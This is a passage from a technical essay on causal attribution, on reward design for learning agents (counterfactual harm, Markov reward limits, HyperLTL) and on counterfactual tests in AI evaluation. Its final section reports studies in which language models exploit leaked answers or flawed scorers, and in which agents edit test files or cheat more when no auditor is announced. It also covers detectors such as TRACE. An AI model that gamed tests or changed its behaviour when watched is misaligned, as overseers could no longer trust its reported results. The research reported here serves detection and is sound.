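| DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning | 77.8 | 79.2 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 32.1 |

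DeepSeek R1 could predict what the machine would do at 96% of steps, but where some input mattered, it found the right set of inputs less than a third of the time. Extended reasoning helped a lot with recognising that no input mattered, but very little in cases where some input did.

When the models without extended reasoning got a step wrong, they named an unnecessary input in over 94% of cases, often by copying the condition attached to the machine's transition. DeepSeek V3.2 did this on 74% of the steps where some input mattered. When Holzer and colleagues hid three quarters of the machine's transitions, DeepSeek's accuracy at simulation fell from 79.5% to 31.8%, but its accuracy at naming causes fell only from 24.4% to 21.0%. It can't have been using the transitions much to name causes. A labeller with this habit would tend to credit the treatment in the recovery system, which is the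 error the hospital most wants to avoid.

The numbers are only a rough guide to what models can do. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may do much better. A step counts as right only if the set matches exactly, and an answer that the scoring program can't parse gets no credit. When two inputs are interchangeable, as in the either-way system, the answer key lists each as a separate minimal set, so a model that names both together, as Halpern's 2015 definition would, gets the step wrong.

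Training helps somewhat. After training on a mixture that included TempoBench problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 0% to 15.2% on the steps where some input mattered. Holzer and colleagues conclude that causal attribution is a distinct skill that models can learn. They may be right, but the same model reached 13.3% after training on ordinary instructions and code, with no TempoBench problems. It had also started from 0% on simulation, so part of the gain may just come from learning the required answer format.

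A language model isn't needed to label a machine like those in TempoBench, because CORP can compute the label from the same description. A hospital would be more tempted to ask a language model about a patient for whom it has no equations. The model would then have to guess the equations before reasoning from them, which is harder than the task in the table, and there would be no answer key to check the result against.

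## Causal conditions as rewards for a learning agent

A hospital without equations or a trustworthy labeller could use a learning agent. The hospital would choose a reward, let the agent try treating and not treating, and keep the policy with the higher reward. Learning amounts to an experiment because the agent compares what happens under different policies, whereas a monitor evaluates a single run.

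Suppose the hospital gives the agent a reward of 1 when a patient gets well and subtracts 0.1 for each treatment. Someone else also gives every patient the second compound.

| System | Return if the agent treats | Return if it doesn't | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.9 | 0 | treat |
| Recovery | 0.9 | 1 | don't treat |
| Side-channel | 0.9 | 1 | don't treat |

The treated patient's run is the same in all three systems and earns a reward of 0.9 in each. That reward doesn't show whether the treatment worked for any one patient, but the agent still learns to treat only where the treatment works, because it has also tried withholding it.

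This reward needs three levels: well without treatment, well with it, and ill. An LTL objective has only two, since it scores a policy by the probability that a formula is true. If the formula were "the patient eventually gets well", the agent would treat in the drug system and be indifferent in the other two. Subramani and colleagues give the general result that, in a deterministic environment, no LTL objective can put three deterministic policies in a strict order.

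### Why no reward separates the linked pair

The agent's return on a run τ is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step:

*G*(τ) = *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

A standard learner tries to maximise the expected return *J*(π), which is the average of *G* over the runs that its policy π produces.

In the linked pair, where both compounds come in one kit, a policy is just a number *p*, the probability of giving the kit. Whichever compound does the curing, the run {*t*, *s*} {*r*} … occurs with probability *p* and the run { } { } … with probability 1 − *p*. So in both systems

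*J*(π) = *p* · *G*({*t*, *s*} {*r*} …) + (1 − *p*) · *G*({ } { } …)

If giving the kit earns more than withholding it in the linked drug system, it also earns more in the linked side-channel system, and by the same amount.

The argument holds however *G* is computed, whether from rewards for single steps, by a reward machine, or by a function that scores the whole run at the end. It also holds for agents that don't use an average, such as a risk-averse agent or one that only needs the recovery rate to reach 90%, because they still evaluate a distribution of runs, and that distribution is the same in both systems. The learning algorithm doesn't matter either, provided the agent learns only from its runs and rewards. Its data then has the same distribution in both systems, so it is as likely to learn any given policy in one as in the other.

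To get different behaviour, the hospital has to either give the agent another action, such as removing *s* from the kit, or compute the score from something other than the run. Path-specific objectives compute the score from a causal model. Compiling a reward machine from the equations also works, but each system needs its own machine.

### Subtracting a baseline

Subtracting what would have happened anyway builds a counterfactual into the reward but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Let π₀ be a fixed baseline policy, such as "never treat", and score each policy π by *J*(π) − *J*(π₀). The second term is the same for every π, so the policies rank as they would by *J*(π) alone.

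A more ambitious version compares each patient's result with what the same patient's result would have been under the baseline. Let *U* be the patient's actual result and *U*₀ the result the baseline would have produced with the same background factors. The average of *U* − *U*₀ is E[*U*] − E[*U*₀], and E[*U*₀] doesn't depend on π. The ranking of policies is therefore the same as before, and computing individual counterfactuals adds nothing to it.

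The counterfactuals matter only if gains and losses count differently. Define

benefit = max(0, *U* − *U*₀)

harm = max(0, *U*₀ − *U*)

The difference *U* − *U*₀ is benefit minus harm. A trial determines the average difference, but many combinations of benefit and harm can produce the same average.

The two coin models show this. The average difference is 0 in each, but benefit and harm are both 0 in the unaffected model and both 1/2 in the flip model, where half the patients recover only with treatment and half only without it. If we subtract λ times the harm from each policy's score, with λ above 0, treating nobody scores 0.5 in both models, while treating everybody scores 0.5 in the unaffected model and 0.5 − 0.5λ in the flip model. With this penalty, the two policies tie in the unaffected model but treating nobody ranks higher in the flip model, even though both models have the same runs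 with the same probabilities.

### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm this way, relative to a default action such as giving no treatment. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it.

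The causal model has three independent hidden traits. Half the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if allergic, which also has probability 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%. But treatment 2 kills robust patients who are allergic, and they are 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

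| Action | Recovery rate | Benefit | Harm | Recovery rate minus harm (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises recovery is indifferent between the treatments, but doctors prefer treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues. If the agent's objective also subtracts a penalty for harm, the agent prefers treatment 1 too.

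The benefit column gives the share of patients who recovered and would have died untreated, which is what "cured because of the treatment" means under the but-for test. An agent that gets 1 for each such cure, and nothing otherwise, will choose treatment 2. It has no reason to protect robust patients, because it gets no reward when they recover. A condition that works for judging whether the treatment cured one patient can therefore be a bad reward. The hospital would need to reward all recoveries, or penalise harm as well.

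### Why factual objectives fail

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it is the average of a score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards are factual, and so is a reward model learned from human ratings if these three are its only inputs.

A designer could try to fix the example by scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1. The agent then picks treatment 1, as intended. Now suppose a second hospital uses the same objective, but there treatment 1 causes the allergic reaction and treatment 2 merely fails in resistant patients. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so each action gets the same score as in the first hospital. The agent picks treatment 1 again, and 10% of its patients die who would have lived untreated. Retraining the agent in the second hospital wouldn't help, because its data there would be no different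 from the first hospital's.

Richens and colleagues prove a general version. They call an objective strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximises the objective chooses an action even though another would be at least as useful and less harmful. Suppose there is a default action and at least two others, and the user's preferences depend on more than the choice of action. Then for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise makes that objective strictly harmful. The harm-penalised objective is not strictly harmful in any environment, as long as λ is above 0.

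The theorem's statement omits an exception, an objective that rewards only the default action. An agent that maximises this objective always takes the default action, which does no harm because harm is measured against that default. Such an objective is useless for treating anyone, so the exception doesn't make factual objectives a practical way to avoid harm.

Penalising harm requires knowing how much harm there is, which can't be determined from the trial. With recovery rates of 80% and 50%, the harm of either treatment could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues point out that one can compute an upper bound on harm without knowing the causal model, but in this example the bound is 0.2 for both treatments. Choosing between them requires more information, such as the result of a test for the allergy.

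### Harm and risk

Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It rescales the investment or, if it is risk-averse enough, cancels it. Penalising variance counts the market's ups and downs, which Alice had already accepted, as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm multiplies the investment by 20 if the penalty is small and makes the trade if the penalty is large.

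Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of how symptoms respond to dose that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day without a penalty and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, accepting 0.2% less effect halves the expected harm, and accepting 2% less removes 90% of it.

A penalty on variance would also lower the dose here, because outcomes vary more at higher doses. But suppose instead that untreated patients' outcomes vary a lot and higher doses reduce that variation. The same penalty then leads to a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one that maximises the effect.

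The harm figures depend on a counterfactual assumption that can't be tested with the trial data. The fitted model has three random terms: two that scale with the dose, and one that is present even at dose zero. To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues replace them with a single random term that gives the same spread of outcomes at each dose. This doesn't change the predictions for any trial, but it does change how much the drug's effect varies between patients. For example, suppose the term present at dose zero has a standard deviation of 3, and the dose-dependent terms together have a standard deviation of 4. Treated outcomes then have a standard deviation of 5. The difference between a patient's treated and untreated outcomes has a standard deviation of 4 with separate terms, but only 5 − 3 = 2 with the single term. Keeping the terms separate would therefore give more harm at the same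 dose. The advice to lower the dose may well still hold, but the 90% figure depends on using the single term.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern dispute this definition and propose one that uses actual causation instead of the but-for test and accounts for the other actions the agent could have taken. Their definition can count treatment 1 as harmful, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures harm against no treatment or a placebo, and that the rival definition takes too much computation for cases like continuous doses. Both points are fair, but under the but-for test, a patient in the backup system who gets both compounds gains no benefit from the treatment, even though the treatment cured them.

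### Which objectives could carry a causal condition

Other theorems about what rewards can't express have a different source, the restriction to Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of runs. They prove that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

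In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Two of the four policies qualify, but any Markov reward that makes both optimal also makes the other two optimal. Markov rewards also cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all of the environments some sets were inexpressible.

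More memory would solve the grid problem, since a reward machine can store the first direction and reward the agent for repeating it. Similarly, Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces the standard risk-averse preferences when γ is at least 0.5, but a suitable function of the whole run does. No function of the run, including a reward machine, helps with the linked pair.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a task, if one exists, in a single environment or in several at once. Another of their theorems is closer to the hospital's problem. It shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even when no single reward works in all of them. They conclude that the designer may need to know precisely which environment the agent will face. The linked pair is an extreme case, because the hospital wants different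 policies in the two environments but each policy has the same return in both.

The 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare differ considerably in what they can express. Some can express "recover with probability at least one half", which an average of scores for individual runs cannot. But each fixed specification in any of the 17 ranks the policies in the linked pair identically. Fifteen of the formalisms use the environment only to determine how likely each run is, and the other two score or order the policies directly, without using the environment.

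The modal rewards of Skalse and Abate do better because they take the environment's transition function as an input. Suppose the model of the hospital includes a state in which the patient has *t* but not *s*, even though no patient is ever in it. Under the transition function, that state leads to recovery in the linked drug system and to continued illness in the linked side-channel system. A modal reward can therefore be defined to reward giving the kit only if that state leads to recovery. Modal rewards cannot distinguish the coin models, because their transition functions are the same.

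The table shows whether a single specification can rank "treat" and "don't treat" differently in the two systems of each pair.

| Objective | What the score depends on | Drug and recovery | Linked pair | Coin models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward, reward machine, LTL or any other score for runs | the run | yes | no | no |
| Score for the distribution of runs | how likely each run is | yes | no | no |
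| Direct ranking of policies | the policy | no | no | no |
| Modal reward | the step and the transition function | yes | if the model includes *t* without *s* | no |
| Path-specific objective | a causal model and a forbidden route | yes | yes | no |
| Harm-penalised objective, default "no treatment" | a causal model and a default action | yes | no | yes |

The objectives in the last two rows fail in different cases because they make different comparisons. In the linked pair, the kit harms nobody compared with no treatment, so a harm penalty has no effect. The coin models contain no forbidden route, so a condition on routes has no effect there. A hospital that cares about both routes and harm needs an objective that includes both comparisons and a causal model detailed enough to compute them.

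### Learning from conditions on several runs

A reward can also depend on more than one run. In *HYPRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) train agents on goals written in HyperLTL. Their main example is a wildfire on a grid, where a firefighter has to put out every fire and a medic has to reach every victim. The two must stay within communication range, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula has the form "for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic such that …".

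The method, HypRL, has three steps:

1. Replace each "there is a run" with a function that constructs the run from the runs introduced before it. In the example, the medic's behaviour becomes a response to the firefighter's.
2. Turn the rest of the formula into a number, called its robustness, that measures how far the runs are from violating it. A condition such as "the distance is below 3" becomes 3 minus the distance. "And" and "always" take the minimum of the values they combine, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum.
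3. Sample one run for each quantifier, all at the same time, and use the robustness so far as the reward in an ordinary learning algorithm.

Hsu and colleagues tested it on four kinds of problem. In the first, two agents must cross a grid to separate goals without colliding. The table shows the average number of steps, with average collisions in brackets. They compared it with a standard algorithm, CQ-learning, both alone and with a "shield", a safety program built in advance that blocks dangerous moves.

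| Map | CQ-learning | With shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 (0.19) | 17.4 (0) | 7.6 (0.25) |
| Pentagon | 36.5 (0.28) | 75.2 (0) | 11.9 (0.53) |
| SUNY | 12.0 (0.01) | 11.5 (0) | 12.5 (0) |
| MIT | 41.3 (0.20) | 33.5 (0) | 23.2 (0) |

HypRL found the shortest routes on three of the four maps. But on ISR and Pentagon, its agents had more collisions on average than those trained by CQ-learning alone, even though the formula forbids collisions. Training makes a formula more likely to hold but does not guarantee it.

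In the wildfire task on a 3 × 3 grid, HypRL's medic needed about 144 steps to reach all the victims, compared with 787 under a hand-designed reward. On a 5 × 5 grid, HypRL's medic needed about 8,060 steps, and the hand-designed reward produced no rescue within 10,000. HypRL also collected several times as much treasure in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test of competing goals. The fourth problem was the Post Correspondence Problem, which asks for a sequence of dominoes whose top and bottom rows spell the same string. HypRL found more matches than the baseline with sets of five and six dominoes, though no algorithm can solve every instance.

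The but-for formula is also written in HyperLTL, so HypRL could take it as a goal, but it would reward the wrong behavior. HypRL trains all the policies, including those for the "for every" runs, to make the formula true. The but-for formula begins "if a patient had the treatment and got well", so the easiest way to make it true is never to treat anybody. Replacing "if" with "and" removes that solution. But the policy for the counterpart run would then earn its reward when the untreated patient stays ill, so training would favor making that patient worse if the policy had any means of doing so.

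The runs are also samples from separate copies of the environment, each with its own chance events, so HypRL can't distinguish the coin models. To distinguish them, both runs would need the same coin, and the second policy would have to be the first with the treatment removed, so it would have nothing to learn. HypRL was designed to coordinate several agents, and it does that well without such a link between runs.

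### Running the task again under changed conditions

Researchers can have an AI model attempt the same task twice from the same starting point, which is impossible when treating a patient. They use this to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in its reward without doing the intended task.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) trained language models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one version of the 24,379 mathematics training problems, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. For programming, they either put a solution in the prompt or accepted any program that contained the word "else".

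They needed to know which successful answers came from a loophole, and used two tests:

- For leaked answers, they replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed.
- For flawed scoring, they scored the same response again with the flaw removed.

The wrong-answer test is a but-for test with three possible values: a correct leak, a wrong leak and no leak. Wang and colleagues describe it as stricter than removing the leak. A model might copy a leaked answer even though it could solve the problem itself. If the leak is removed, the model solves the problem, just as the second compound takes over in the backup system, and the copying goes unnoticed, whereas a wrong leak exposes it. But the test has the same weakness as the three-dose example with the harmful half dose, because a model that solved the problem honestly when the leak was correct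 might still be misled by a wrong one.

Scoring a response again involves no such doubt, because the response stays fixed and the scoring program is known. The test shows exactly whether the response would have earned the reward without the flaw, but it doesn't show why the model wrote it. A response with a negative number gets the same label whether the model made an honest mistake or added the minus sign on purpose.

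Wang and colleagues used these labels to evaluate TRACE, a detector that needs no knowledge of the loophole. TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at various points, forces an answer, and measures how early the answer earns the reward. This roughly tests whether the model took the intended route, by checking whether it would have succeeded without the rest of its reasoning. If it would have, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

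In one experiment with a three-billion-parameter model, TRACE's F1 score in mathematics was close to 1.0, while a larger language model that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1. TRACE sets its alarm threshold using the model as it was before training, so it could also flag a model that had legitimately learned to solve problems with less reasoning.

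Tests of this kind can show how quickly hacking spreads during training. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses counterfactual tests to label responses in two settings with loopholes in the prompt. It reports that hacked responses reached 92% after 20 training steps in mathematics and 81% after 300 steps in programming. In a third setting, with logic questions, they reached 78.3% after 30 steps, but a language model judge labeled these responses without a check of what would have happened under other conditions.

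*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tests agents that can edit files. Each of its 20 programming tasks includes one test that contradicts the written specification, so no correct program passes every test. For example, one specification asks for a palindrome checker that ignores case and punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Agents are told that the task counts as accepted when all tests pass, and that they must not change the test file. In the main experiment of 600 episodes, each model attempted each task once under each of six conditions. In some conditions, the agent saw a notice that a human auditor would review every file change.

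An episode counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its program passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original tests. Restoring the tests works like removing the flaw from a scoring program. The agent's program stays fixed, and rerunning it shows exactly what it does on the original tests.

The audit notice supports a weaker conclusion. Comparing episodes with and without the notice shows how it changes the average rate of cheating. The comparison doesn't show whether a particular agent that behaved well would have cheated without the notice, since a second attempt can also turn out differently by chance. The same limit applies to a follow-up that added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to obey the specification and leave the contradictory test failing. If cheating falls, some agents had probably thought the user wanted them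 to pass the tests.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong leaked answer | the leak | the model and the problem | Would the model have failed if the leak had been wrong? |
| Corrected scoring | the scoring program | the response | Would this response have earned the reward without the flaw? |
| Shortened reasoning | the later reasoning | the problem and the earlier reasoning | Would the model have succeeded without the rest of its reasoning? |
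| Restored tests | the test file | the agent's program | Would this program have passed the original tests? |
| Audit notice or added sentence | the instructions | the model and the task | How does the rate of cheating change on average? |

Testers could get closer to a counterfactual about a single attempt by reusing the same random numbers in the second run. They can do this with a language model because the rule that turns random numbers into words is known software that they can run. A similar counterfactual about a patient requires an assumption about how chance works, such as the Gumbel-max model.

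A trainer could also use such a test as the reward. In a simulator of the linked pair, the trainer could rerun every successful treatment with *s* removed from the kit and reward the agent only if the patient still recovered. Giving the kit would then earn a reward in the linked drug system but not in the linked side-channel system. The return argument doesn't apply, because the reward depends on a run that the agent's own policy never produces. But the simulator's builder has to decide what happens to a patient who gets *t* without *s*, and the agent will learn whatever follows from that decision, even if the decision is wrong.
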